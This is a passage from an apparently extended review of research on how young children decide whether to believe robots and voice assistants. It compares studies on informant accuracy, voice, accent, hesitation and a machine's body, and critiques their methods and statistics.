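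The age difference is less certain than the overall result because dividing the sample at its median age leaves only about 15 children for each combination of age, informant and accuracy. Li and Yow's *Do children really have a trust bias?*, an earlier conference abstract also describing 120 children, reports that the children as a whole accepted less from the inaccurate robot than from the inaccurate human.

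### A robot and a human who disagree

When a robot and a human give different answers, children sometimes prefer the robot's. In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (Stower, Kappas and Sommer, 2024), 111 children aged three to six watched online videos of a robot and a human naming things. In some children's videos both were reliable, in others only the robot was, and in the rest only the human was. The children then chose which one to ask about a new object, heard both answers and said which name they thought was right.

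If only one speaker had been reliable, children preferred the names given by that speaker, whether robot or human. If both had been reliable, they tended to prefer the robot's. When judging mistakes, they saw an unreliable human, but not an unreliable robot, as doing things on purpose.

Children's liking for the robot followed a different pattern from their belief in what it said. When the researchers asked whom they would tell a secret to, want as a friend or prefer as a teacher, children favoured the robot much more strongly than they did in the naming task. A robot's mistakes did not necessarily make children less keen on its company. Measuring only how much they liked the robot would therefore not have shown that they had noticed its errors.

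Dolan (2024) reports in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* that younger children preferred the robot more strongly, while older children moved towards the human, especially when the human had been reliable. But in two other studies, older children were more willing than younger ones to favour a reliable robot over an unreliable human. Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, summarises an experiment by Baumann and colleagues in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot rather than an incompetent human, while three-year-olds had no preference. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar pattern with informants that gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with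 an accurate robot against an inaccurate human, while five-year-olds sided with whichever had been accurate.

Novelty might explain some of the robot's appeal in Stower's study, because a robot is more interesting than another adult and the children saw it only briefly. They watched it on a screen at home while a parent guided them through the questions.

### A good partner who starts making mistakes

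Most of these experiments give an informant a fixed record of accuracy and then test the child. Outside the laboratory, a machine may be right for weeks before it makes a mistake. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, studied this change from accurate to inaccurate in 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults.

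Each child played a word-guessing game over Zoom with a partner on video, either a Nao robot or a young woman called Anne. The screen showed an unfamiliar object and three made-up names. The partner guessed first ("I think it is a lorp"), then the child chose a name, and a bell or buzzer signalled whether it was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each error, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", others added "I am so sorry", and others pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one".

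In the first round, before the children knew anything about their partner's abilities, 61% followed Anne and 62% followed the robot, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. Agreement rose equally for both as the partner proved right. After one error, most children still took the partner's suggestion (57% to 68%, depending on the partner and how it reacted to the error). After a second error, 25% to 43% did so in five of the six groups. In the sixth, where Anne had gloated about misleading them, only two of 28 children still followed her. After a third error, no group was above 25%.

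The four- to seven-year-olds in Flanagan's study were therefore more forgiving than the three-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' study, who treated a speaker who was wrong one time in four like one who was always wrong. But Pasquini's children could turn to a second speaker who had been right more often. Flanagan's could only make their own guess between two unfamiliar names, so it was sensible to follow a partner who had been right four times out of five.

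The older children in the study trusted their partner less throughout, even while the partner was right. Six- and seven-year-olds also lost more trust than adults once the errors began, while four- and five-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group. School-age children were warier than adults of a partner who made mistakes, whether it was a robot or a woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have just started school take a word game more seriously than preschoolers do, because adults now expect them to get words right.

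The clearest difference between robot and human was that six- and seven-year-olds trusted a robot that apologised for its errors more than a woman who apologised in the same words. Flanagan and colleagues think that children of this age may hear an adult's "sorry" as good manners but take a robot's as sincere, because people don't expect a machine to apologise. The result needs repeating before anyone builds on it. The odds of following the apologetic robot were 3.3 times the odds of following the apologetic woman, but the margin of error runs from 1.1 to 10.2. The researchers had also planned a different analysis before choosing this one, and each age group had only about 14 children paired with the apologetic robot and 14 with the apologetic woman.

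### Winning trust back

*Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a partner can regain a child's trust after a run of errors. The study tested 94 children in Milan, aged three, five, seven and nine. Each child played a guessing game live with a Nao robot and with an adult, on different days. A second adult hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed where it was, and then the child guessed.

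The researchers had fixed the outcomes beforehand. The partner was always right until the child had copied its guess three times in a row, then always wrong until the child had gone against it three times in a row, then right again. Each phase lasted at most ten rounds. Children who copied sooner, or took longer to stop copying, scored higher on an eight-point scale of trust.

Children trusted their partner less in the last phase than in the first, by 1.2 points on average, so later success did not fully make up for the errors. This was equally true of the robot and the adult. Three-year-olds trusted their partner more than every older group did, regardless of which partner they had.

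A difference between children's trust in the robot and in the adult appeared only after the researchers adjusted for performance on false belief tasks. With that adjustment, children overall trusted the robot more. Seven-year-olds also trusted the robot more, by 1.3 points, but three-year-olds trusted the adult more, by 1.0 point. The three-year-olds' difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, which would not normally count as reliable, and the researchers call it a trend in their abstract.

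The game is only a loose measure of whether children believe what they are told. The partner could not see where the doll went, so its successes looked like luck. Children who did well on the false belief tasks trusted it less, perhaps because they realised this, although they also tended to be older. The scoring is also lenient, since a child who picked boxes at random would match the partner three times running within ten rounds about half the time. And because there are only two boxes, a partner that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, so a child who stopped copying may have spotted the pattern rather than lost faith in the partner.

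### Alexa against a classmate or a teacher

Many children already know a voice assistant by name and have some idea of what it is for. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 children aged four to six whether they would take a science question, such as how fish breathe underwater, to the assistant they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google) or to a person. The person was "a child like you" for 143 of the children and a teacher from their school for the other 167. The experimenter then read out one explanation from the assistant and one from the person.

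One informant gave a reason, saying that fish take in water through their gills and absorb oxygen from it into their blood. The other gave a circular explanation, saying that fish breathe under the water and do not live or move around on land. The assistant always gave the better explanation for half of the children, and the person always did for the other half.

Before hearing any explanations, most children chose to ask the assistant, whether the alternative was another child or a teacher. They also favoured its explanations across the five questions. Six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did, but age made no difference when the alternative was another child.

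Haber and colleagues conclude that children often judge people by the quality of their explanations but may not apply the same standard to voice assistants. Part of their evidence is that children who sided with the teacher had more often heard her give the better explanation, while the equivalent difference among children who sided with the assistant was sometimes not statistically reliable. But each child had to choose one or the other, so each additional child who sided with the teacher meant one fewer for the assistant. Suppose the teacher gave good explanations to one group of 80 children and circular ones to another, and 30 children in the first group and 12 in the second sided with her. The other 50 and 68 would have sided with the assistant. The difference is 18 children either way, but it is easier to detect between 12 and 30 than between 50 and 68. Over all five questions, children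 favoured the assistant's explanations more often when they were the better ones.

The children's separate ratings of each informant are better evidence. They tended to call the assistant good at explaining even when its explanations were circular. They called the teacher good at explaining when she gave reasons, but no more often than chance when her explanations were circular. So the children did seem to judge the assistant less strictly than the teacher.

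The design may have exaggerated the assistant's lead. Haber and colleagues acknowledge that each child heard about the assistant they knew best but saw only a picture of an unnamed teacher or child. A child's own teacher might have done better, since preschoolers in Corriveau and Harris's experiment strongly favoured a teacher they knew. The experimenter also used an unusual question to measure endorsement, "Do you like what Alexa or the child said?", and a child can like an explanation without believing it.

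The children's existing opinion of Alexa was enough to produce the preference. The sound of its voice cannot have produced it directly, because the experimenter read out every explanation.

### Asking a machine and believing it

Children who are eager to ask a machine questions do not necessarily believe its answers. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) placed 30 five- and six-year-olds in a room with an Amazon Echo speaker and a young woman called Sami. The children chose whether to ask the Echo or Sami where three obscure animals came from. Both then answered, whichever one the children had chosen. The Echo said, correctly, that the thorny dragon lives in Australia, and Sami said Israel.

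The children chose to ask the Echo about 70% of the time, according to the researchers' statistical model. They believed it about 60% of the time, which did not differ reliably from chance. Wojcik and colleagues suggest that children may ask a smart speaker questions because it is fun to talk to, rather than because they consider it reliable. They also note that Sami was present, so a child may have felt obliged to side with her. The study had only 30 children answering three questions each, so it could not rule out a modest preference for believing the Echo.

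In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed 90 children in China, aged four to six, videos of a Xiaomi smart speaker and a woman giving conflicting answers, after telling the children that both knew the answer. The children trusted the speaker more than the woman, and six-year-olds were keener to ask it than younger children were. In a second experiment, with 90 children aged three to five, the researchers varied which informant was accurate. The children no longer preferred the speaker when it was inaccurate, though three-year-olds were less sensitive to its errors than four- and five-year-olds.

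Children therefore seem to start with this preference and revise it once they can check the answers. In Haber's study they had little chance to check, since few four-year-olds know how fish breathe.

### What a machine can be expected to know

A machine might have information about how far away the moon is but not about what a child had for breakfast. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* reports that the psychologist Judith Danovitch overheard her four-year-old son asking Siri, "What color shirt am I wearing?" She thought he was testing the limits of what Siri could answer, which her research suggests children often do at about that age.

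*Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared how children aged four to five and seven to eight trusted an unfamiliar voice assistant on lasting facts, changing facts and personal information. Older children trusted the assistant more on both kinds of fact, and nearly all of them thought a human was the better source on personal matters. Younger children distinguished less clearly between facts and personal matters. In Girouard's conference abstract *Is the Device Always Right?* (2021), it was the younger group who trusted the assistant to supply personal information about the researcher.

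Li and colleagues criticise how both experiments in the 2022 paper measured trust. In the first, the assistant and the human gave the same answer and children judged whether each was correct. Young children often say yes to everything, so their agreement may not show trust. In the second, children said who could give the right answer but never heard an answer, so the experiment measured what they expected of a source rather than whether they would accept what it told them.

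Their own experiment had children choose between actual answers. Some chose names for invented objects, and others chose how to behave at an invented people's festival, such as what to wear. Children were very slightly less willing to ask the speaker about customs than about objects. By about seven or eight, children clearly expect a machine to know facts but not private matters, while preschoolers show this expectation only weakly.

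### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared a machine with a human gave the following results.

| Experiment | Age | Machine | Informants answering each question | Machine compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow | 3–5 | Nao | One | Equal if accurate; if inaccurate, younger children accepted less from the robot |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 4–7 | Nao | One | No overall difference |
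| Di Dio and colleagues | 3–9 | Nao | One | No overall difference at first; robot favoured after adjustment for false belief scores |
| Stower and colleagues | 3–6 | Robot | Two | Robot favoured if both were accurate |
| Wojcik and colleagues | 5–6 | Amazon Echo | Two | Echo favoured for asking; no reliable difference in belief |
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | 4–6 | Xiaomi speaker | Two | Speaker favoured |
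| Haber and colleagues | 4–6 | Alexa, Siri or Google | Two | Assistant favoured |

Much of the disagreement between the experiments disappears when they are sorted by the number of informants. When children heard only one informant, they favoured the machine overall only in Di Dio's adjusted results. When they chose between a machine and a human, they favoured the machine on at least one measure in all four studies. A child who would believe either informant still has to pick one when they disagree, and may pick the robot because robots are exciting. With only one informant, the same child would believe either the robot or the human, so this preference would not show. Li and Yow's finding that children trusted accurate robots and humans equally is therefore compatible with Stower's finding that children preferred the robot.

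Most of the robot studies used a different number of informants from the voice assistant studies, so the type of machine may matter as well. Children who use Alexa at home have reason to think it answers factual questions well, but they have no such experience with a Nao robot.

Age does not explain why the results differ. In Li and Yow's study, younger children judged the robot more harshly than the human. In Baumann's and Goldman's studies, three-year-olds sided less readily than five-year-olds with an accurate robot against an inaccurate human. In Stower's study, however, it was the younger children who favoured the robot. In the voice assistant studies, older children favoured the machine more than younger children did in China, but favoured the teacher more in the United States. The human was an unfamiliar woman in China but a teacher in the United States, and six-year-olds may have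 learned at school to rely on teachers.

The results do not split neatly between live play and video either. Flanagan's video game showed no overall difference between robot and human, and neither did Di Dio's live game before the adjustment. Children might still favour a person in the room out of politeness, as Wojcik and colleagues suspected they did with Sami, but they would not feel that pressure from Haber's pictures of a teacher or a child. None of these researchers tested this by running the same task both live and on video.

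The studies agree more about accuracy. From about four or five, children trust a machine that has been right over one that has been wrong, and will side with an accurate machine against an inaccurate human. Three-year-olds do so less consistently. The studies also agree that children start trusting without proof of competence. A machine's record can still matter far more than the fact that it is a machine. In Flanagan's game, most children agreed with the robot or the human at first, and the two rates were one percentage point apart. After three errors by either, a quarter of children or fewer still agreed with it.

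A difference in accuracy could easily hide the effect of a voice or a body, so the informants need equal track records. *Living in a digital ecology* kept the records equal when 180 Chinese preschoolers heard a voice assistant, a robot or a human. Even with equal records, comparing a Nao robot with a woman can't isolate the effect of voice, face or movement, because the two differ in all three. The machines in these experiments also had little opportunity to gain children's trust through conversation, because the robots followed scripts and, even in Haber's 2026 study, the experimenter supplied the assistant's words.

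## Does the sound of a machine's voice change what children accept from it?

A lively voice can hold young children's attention and help them retell a robot's story weeks later. The storytelling experiments described below did not test whether it also makes children believe the robot more.

A voice has at least four properties that could matter, and each can vary independently. Expressiveness is how much the pitch, loudness and timing change with the meaning and mood of the words. Naturalness is how closely the voice resembles a human one. A bored person reading aloud sounds natural but not expressive, while a film robot can be expressive without sounding human. Accent suggests where a speaker comes from. Confidence cues, such as falling pitch or an "um", make a speaker sound sure or unsure.

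### How text-to-speech sets pitch, speed and pauses

Romeo, Torre and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, built a text-to-speech system from three programs to give a robot a synthetic voice. The first program converted written text into a sequence of speech sounds, marked the stressed syllables and used the punctuation to place pauses. The second set the length and pitch of the sounds and produced a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each frequency over time. The third turned the spectrogram into audible sound. The system was trained on 19 hours of audiobooks read by a professional narrator.

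The second program also let the researchers set pitch and duration, and they used it to match the new voice's speed to that of the robot's built-in voice, about three and a half syllables a second. The built-in voice was metallic and childlike, while the new one sounded like an adult woman. Although the new voice was more natural, the metallic voice's pitch varied about twice as much in a 13-second sample (a standard deviation of 92 Hz against 43 Hz).

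None of the three programs checks whether a sentence is true, so they treat a false statement that ends in a full stop the same way as a true one. In *Robot speech*, Hanulíková and colleagues (2026) point out that most text-to-speech systems learn from monologues such as audiobooks and struggle to reproduce the hesitations of conversation. Narrators reading from a script have little reason to say "um", so a voice trained on them will tend to sound fluent whatever it is reading.

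### Expressive and flat storytellers

In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues (2017) varied a robot's voice while keeping its words and movements the same. An actress recorded every line twice, once expressively and once imitating a flat computer voice. The researchers used an actress because no synthetic voice then had the range of a human one. They raised the pitch of both recordings to make them sound childlike. The robot, Tega, had red and blue fur and an animated face on a phone screen.

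Forty-five children from the Boston area, aged five on average, each heard one version of Tega tell a picture-book story about a boy looking for his frog. Tega paused eleven times to ask questions, such as how the boy felt. The children then retold the story to a toucan puppet that had supposedly slept through it, and some retold it again four to six weeks later.

In the first retelling, children who had heard the expressive voice reused more of Tega's phrases than those who had heard the flat voice (6.7 on average, against 4.5). Their stories were no longer than the other group's in that retelling, but averaged 169 words against 125 in the second. Face-tracking software also detected more signs of concentration, engagement and surprise in the expressive-voice group as they listened. The two groups liked Tega equally, and most children gave it the highest possible rating.

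The study was exploratory and made many comparisons, and several of the differences barely reached statistical significance. The comparison between the two retellings included only 29 children.

These measures also don't show whether the children believed Tega, since a child can repeat a story about a frog without thinking that it happened. The vocabulary test came closest, because a child who didn't know a word had to rely on the robot for its meaning. Tega used words such as "crag" and "antlers" in the story, and the children later picked the picture that matched each word. The two groups did about equally well, with 3.8 words out of six for the expressive voice and 4.2 for the flat one. But three of the six words came from a version of the story that the child had not heard, and some children probably knew some of the words already. A better test of belief would have had the toucan call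 the crag something else, so that the child had to choose between the toucan's word and Tega's.

In *Robot, tell me a tale!* (Conti, Cirasa and colleagues, 2020), 81 Italian kindergarten children aged five and six heard two Hans Christian Andersen tales, "The Ugly Duckling" and "The Emperor's New Clothes". The storyteller was either a Nao robot or a human, and either expressive or static. The children then drew what they remembered, and the researchers counted the story elements and details in each drawing.

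Children remembered more from the expressive robot than from the static one. The expressive robot did about as well as the expressive human and better than the static human, though it was less effective with the sad story about the duckling than with the one about the emperor. The expressive Nao varied its pitch and volume, but it also stood up, gestured and changed the colour of its eyes, while the static one sat still and spoke in a monotone. The children might therefore have remembered the emperor's story because of the robot's gestures, such as clapping its hands at his clothes, rather than its voice.

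In *Young children treat robots as informants*, Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring trust in what a robot says. Two robots that differed in their non-verbal behaviour, but not in the sound of their voices, told three- to five-year-olds about unfamiliar animals. The children were more receptive to the robot whose non-verbal behaviour was more responsive.

### A voice that matches the child's

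People who get on well often start to match each other's speed and pitch when they talk. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, made Tega do the same and tested this on 86 children aged three to eight. Software measured how fast and how high each child spoke, then adjusted Tega's recorded lines to match. An operator also adjusted the volume and chose livelier or calmer movements to suit the child, so this experiment did not isolate the voice either. Some of the children heard a backstory that Tega had trouble hearing and needed practice.

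Children smiled and laughed more when Tega matched their speech. They also paid somewhat less attention to the robot, judging by the direction of their heads, and recognised fewer of the new words from its story. The difference in word recognition may mean little, because 84% of the children recognised at least five of the six words. The researchers had expected the matching voice to improve learning, but on this test it did not. Children used more of the new words in their own retellings only when Tega both matched their speech and had the backstory.

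Tega also made two requests to test whether children would comply. It asked them to talk about an extra picture to help it practise, and it asked for a sticker they had just chosen. The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that children who had both the matching voice and the backstory were more likely to comply with one of the robot's requests. The groups did not differ reliably on either request, or in how thoughtful a goodbye gift they chose for Tega. Combining all three measures showed only a slight tendency in the expected direction, which was not statistically significant. Also, giving a robot a sticker is a favour and does not show that the child believes what the robot says.

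### More natural voices

Modern synthetic voices could be a cause for concern if children more readily obey machines that sound human. Hanulíková and colleagues write that children do comply more with robots that sound more human-like, but the 2025 experiment they cite as evidence, by Romeo and colleagues, tested 60 adults aged 19 to 51.

The adults guided a humanoid robot called Pepper through a maze from another room, watching through its camera. At each junction Pepper recommended a direction, which the participant could follow or ignore. Participants won a second shopping voucher if they found a hidden treasure and got back before Pepper's battery ran out. Some recommendations led to dead ends, after which Pepper denied being at fault, explained what might have gone wrong or promised to do better. Half the participants heard Pepper's built-in metallic voice and half heard the modern synthetic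 one.

Romeo and colleagues' own counts show no overall increase in how often people followed the robot when it had the modern voice, although they concluded that there was one.

| Pepper's response to a mistake | Advice followed with the built-in voice | Advice followed with the modern voice |
|---|---|---|
| Denied being at fault | 145 of 180 (81%) | 141 of 157 (90%) |
| Explained the mistake | 147 of 167 (88%) | 161 of 185 (87%) |
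| Promised to do better | 158 of 181 (87%) | 146 of 184 (79%) |
| All responses | 450 of 528 (85%) | 448 of 526 (85%) |

The modern voice did better when Pepper denied being at fault and worse when it promised to improve, and the two differences cancelled out. The researchers report a general effect of voice, but that effect is almost exactly the difference between the two denial groups, so the statistical model seems to have used those groups as its baseline. They also say that participants rated the built-in voice as more trustworthy in a questionnaire, but their analysis found no overall difference there either. Each combination of voice and response had only ten people, so even the differences within the table need to be replicated.

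The experiment therefore does not show that a more natural voice makes adults more compliant, and it provides no evidence about children. In *Putting Robots in Context*, Romeo, Torre and colleagues found that a robot's voice affected people's trust in one specific context but not in a more general one, so even if a more natural voice does increase compliance in one task, it might not in another.

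A robotic voice does not necessarily reduce children's trust. In Li and Yow's study, children trusted a Nao robot with a robotic voice as much as they trusted a woman when both were accurate, though a liking for the robot's body could have hidden a dislike of its voice.

Naturalness could also affect what children accept by making speech easier or harder to follow. Sivridag and Mani (2025), as described by Hanulíková and colleagues, found that five-year-olds' brains tracked both a robot's synthetic speech and an adult's natural speech, but with a longer delay for the robot. Earlier studies reviewed by Kory Westlund and colleagues found that children aged eight to eleven understood passages less well when a human reader had a hoarse or otherwise impaired voice. A child who misses half of a sentence may reject it or guess, even if they don't doubt the speaker. Experimenters who compare voices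 therefore need to check that children can understand both equally well.

*Social evaluation of text-to-speech voices by adults and children* (Lilley, Dossey and colleagues, 2025) examines how people of different ages judge synthetic speakers. These judgments are useful, but they cannot replace a test of whether children believe what a voice tells them. In Stower's experiment, how much children liked the robot and how often they accepted its answers followed different patterns.

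### Accent

Children are more inclined to believe people who share their accent. Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *Children's selective trust in native-accented speakers*, showed preschoolers films of two people speaking English, one with a native accent and one with a foreign one. Each speaker then silently demonstrated a different use for an unfamiliar object. The children tended to endorse the native-accented speaker's use, even when both speakers had spoken only nonsense.

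These children were learning how to use objects rather than what to call them, and the demonstrations involved no words. They seem to have extended their trust in native-accented speakers to this task, even though accent doesn't indicate who knows how to use an object.

The maker of an AI toy can choose its accent. Ross, Markl and colleagues argue that people are likely to hear human-like synthetic voices as belonging to particular social groups. If young children do this too, they would trust a toy somewhat more if it had their local accent, even though the accent doesn't make the toy more reliable. The same toy would lose that extra trust where people have a different accent.

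There is less direct evidence on synthetic accents, and it comes from older learners. In *Learning outcomes with text-to-speech synthesis of native and non-native English varieties* (2024), students at a Czech university heard a lecture in synthetic English with either a Czech or an American accent. They learned about the same amount with either accent. However, these students were adults and heard no competing answer, whereas Kinzler's preschoolers had to choose between two speakers, which reveals even a weak preference.

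According to Hanulíková and colleagues, field studies have found that a mismatch between a robot's accent and a child's can disrupt their interaction and hinder learning. The robot may also fail to understand the child, since speech recognition still has trouble with children's speech. A child who gives up on a robot for this reason may still believe what it says.

Children do not always prefer familiar accents, either. In earlier work on German, Hanulíková (2024) reported that children socially preferred a second-language accent to a regional native one. A designer can't assume that the most local voice will be the most persuasive, and liking a speaker's accent is again different from accepting what the speaker says.

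### A machine that sounds unsure

A machine could use its voice to warn children that an answer may be wrong, and children might notice. The "uhhh" that put four-year-olds off White's hesitant puppet was a recording, and a voice assistant could play the same sound.

Software can now also imitate a doubtful tone. For *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025) recorded people saying statements about geography and trivia in confident and doubtful tones, then used a commercial voice assistant to clone their voices. In the doubtful recordings, the cloned voices had about the same average pitch as the human ones. Forty Chinese adults rated all the recordings on 16 scales, including trustworthiness and friendliness.

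Adults rated both human and AI voices higher when the tone was confident. The increase was larger for the AI voices, especially on the social scales, but human voices still scored higher on most scales. More expressive human voices were also rated as more socially appealing, but this was not true of the AI voices. If children respond like these adults, a machine's confident tone would matter more than how expressive it sounds in general. However, the adults rated the voices without having to decide whether any of the statements were true.

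Children may not take a machine's "um" as a sign of doubt. Robot designers also use fillers to cover delays and to show that the robot is about to speak. Wigdor and colleagues (2016), whom Hanulíková and colleagues cite, used fillers this way to improve conversations between robots and children. Hanulíková and colleagues warn that disfluencies can also lead children to overestimate a robot's competence. A child who hears "um, let me see" might assume the robot is thinking and trust its answer more.

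In *Does your robot know?*, Beelen, Velner and colleagues (2021) proposed that a robot should start to sound less sure when a child seems to trust it too much. They were designing a robot to help ten- to twelve-year-olds search for information. It would estimate a child's trust from signs in their speech, such as pitch, pauses and laughter. The researchers hoped that the robot's uncertainty would encourage the child to think critically, but they had not yet tested this.

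Under this plan, the robot's hesitation would depend on the child's trust, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong. The robot would sound unsure of correct answers when talking to a trusting child and sure of wrong answers when talking to a sceptical one. A child who learned to read its hesitation as a warning would be misled. Trust would also be hard to measure from children's speech. Velner and colleagues (2024) later found that the pitch variation and intensity of children's speech were only weakly related to their trust in a robot.

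Lowering children's trust may also be difficult. In a pilot study, Beelen and colleagues introduced a child to a robot that had a neutral face, spoke in a monotone and gave wrong answers. The child said that they did not trust it, but added, "if the robot says so, it must be true". In *Designing Conversational Robots with Children during the Pandemic*, Beelen, Velner and colleagues (2022) then had 30 children play a quiz over a video call with two robots, one designed to seem trustworthy and the other untrustworthy. They reported, as a preliminary finding, that the children's trust in both was high. These children were older than most of those in the studies above, so it might be even harder to make younger children wary.

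#### Knowing when to hesitate

Hesitation helps a child only if the system can detect when its answer may be wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often language models guess instead of responding that they do not know. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share to which the model gave a wrong answer.

This guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose a child asks a toy 100 questions, and the model inside it answers 80 correctly. At a guessing rate of 60%, it would answer 12 of the other 20 wrongly and reply "I don't know" to 8. At 5%, it would answer one wrongly and reply "I don't know" to 19.

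Suppose the toy with 12 wrong answers also hesitates 12 times. If it hesitates on exactly those 12, the child can tell which answers are wrong. If it hesitates at random among the 92 answers it gives, about ten of the hesitations will fall on correct answers, and about ten of the wrong answers will sound sure. The toy would sound less certain overall, but the child would be no better at telling which answers to doubt.

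The voice software would also need some signal of the language model's uncertainty. In a system like the one Romeo and colleagues built, the software receives only text, so a guess will sound as certain as a fact unless the model expresses its uncertainty in the words or sends a separate instruction.

Words may express uncertainty to young children better than tone of voice. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, five-year-olds responded to "know", "think" and "guess" more consistently than to pitch. Words can also suggest what to do next, as when a toy says "I'm not sure, let's ask a grown-up". That matters for a child alone with a toy, because children often accept a doubtful answer when nobody offers another. But Birch and colleagues found that even seven- and eight-year-olds gave no credit to a woman who was right to be unsure. Children might therefore trust a toy that always sounds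 certain over one that says when it is unsure, and toy makers have a commercial reason to prefer certainty.

### Should a machine sound like a machine?

Some speech researchers think machines should have expressive voices that nobody could mistake for human. Roger Moore calls such voices "mechanomorphic", meaning suited to the machine's own nature. Hanulíková and colleagues apply the idea to children, suggesting that a robot could vary its rhythm, pitch and emotion to suit the child and the task while still sounding artificial.

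One argument for giving machines an artificial-sounding voice is that listeners who hear fluent, human speech are likely to expect human understanding, which the machine may not have. Children are especially likely to make this mistake because they know less about how machines work. An artificial voice would remind them in every sentence that they are talking to a machine, whereas only their parents would read a warning on the box.

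The storytelling research suggests that a robot may not need to sound human to hold a class's attention. Conti's Nao used the manufacturer's standard synthetic voice, and when it was expressive, children remembered about as much from it as from an expressive human. Flaws in a robot's speech can also prompt children to think about the machine. Tolksdorf and colleagues (2024) found that preschoolers who had met a robot with pronunciation difficulties later talked about its voice and limitations.

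But the proposal rests on the assumption that children will trust a machine more appropriately if it sounds artificial, and the experiments described here do not establish that. Conti measured memory rather than trust, and Tolksdorf's robot mispronounced words, which is different from having an artificial voice. The adults in Romeo's study followed a metallic voice as often as a natural one.

Mechanical voices also have practical drawbacks. Hanulíková and colleagues accept that an overly mechanical voice can seem cold and reduce engagement. For a child learning a language, the fine details of pronunciation may matter as much as expressiveness, and an artificial voice could be a poor model to copy. If synthetic speech takes longer to process, it would most affect the children who struggle most with the language.

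An expressive artificial voice might also remain persuasive, because the proposal changes how human the voice sounds but keeps its liveliness. Children in Kory Westlund's study copied more phrases from the expressive Tega robot. The study did not test whether children who copied the robot's phrases were also more likely to believe it, but a designer worried about undue influence can't rule that out.

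It is also uncertain what a young child would infer from an artificial voice. Hanulíková and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out when children recognise synthetic speech as artificial and how this awareness develops with age. The voice would not make a four-year-old more cautious if the child did not notice it was artificial, and a child who did notice might trust the machine more, since preschoolers in several of the experiments comparing voice assistants with people preferred to take factual questions to the machine.

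## Does a body make a machine more believable?

Five-year-olds who know that a robot has been right will believe it over a woman who has been wrong, whether the robot has a head and arms or looks like a toy truck. A machine's accuracy therefore seems to matter more to them than its shape. Researchers know much less about how shape affects whether children believe a new machine that they have had no chance to check.

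A body can affect children by putting the machine in the room with them, looking human, moving, pointing or feeling soft. Products usually differ in several of these ways at once. A parent who replaces a smart speaker with a talking bear adds a face, fur and something to hug, and probably changes the voice too. To find out which difference matters, an experimenter has to vary one property and hold the others constant.

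| Property | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Having a body at all | The same recording from a plain loudspeaker and from a robot or toy |
| Physical presence | The same robot in the room and on a live video link |
| Human likeness | A humanoid robot and a robot of another shape, with the same voice and behaviour |
| Movement and gesture | The same robot moving and keeping still |
| Softness | The same toy with a furry cover and with a hard shell |

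Both machines must also say the same things and be right equally often. Few experiments with young children meet all these conditions, and some of those that come closest did not measure belief.

A robot's size may also affect whether children believe it. In *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario*, Raggioli, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used Pepper, which is about 1.2 metres tall, as a tutor and the 58 cm Nao as a fellow learner, partly because the two differ in size and apparent authority. But all 16 children met the robots in these roles, so the study can't show whether children find a taller robot more believable.

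### A humanoid robot and a truck

The most direct evidence on human likeness comes from *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which tested Canadian three- and five-year-olds with a robot that was always right and a human who was always wrong. According to Concordia University's account of the research, *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human*, the children watched a video over Zoom of a young woman and a Nao robot sitting side by side with familiar objects between them. The robot named the objects correctly, while the woman called a car a book, a ball a shoe and a cup a dog.

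The woman and the robot then gave different made-up names for the same unfamiliar objects, such as the top of a turkey baster. Five-year-olds chose the robot's names much more often than the woman's, while three-year-olds chose both about equally often.

In a second study, Baumann and colleagues repeated the procedure with new groups of children and replaced Nao with Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck. Five-year-olds again preferred the names the robot gave, and three-year-olds again had no preference. The researchers concluded that a robot's shape does not play a key role in whom children of this age trust.

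Mistaking Nao for a living thing does not explain why the five-year-olds sided with it, either. When the researchers asked what belonged inside each robot, the five-year-olds chose gears over biological organs for both.

The similar results of the two studies don't establish that children trust both robots equally, because each robot competed with the woman and no child had to choose between Nao and Cozmo. Suppose five-year-olds had chosen Nao's names 80% of the time and Cozmo's 68% of the time. With enough children, both studies would show a reliable preference for the robot over the woman, even though children chose the humanoid's names 12 percentage points more often than Cozmo's. Researchers would have to compare the two robots with each other to rule out such a difference.

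The three-year-olds' results are harder to interpret. Baumann and colleagues think that these children give equal weight to an informant's accuracy and to whether it seems alive, so the accurate robot and the inaccurate woman appealed to them equally. But three-year-olds who were confused, or who paid no attention to the earlier mistakes, would also have chosen the two equally often. Repeating the study with an accurate woman and an inaccurate robot could help decide between these explanations. Children who weigh both qualities should strongly prefer the woman, because she would have both, while children who are guessing would still show no preference.

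### A voice assistant and a robot with equal records

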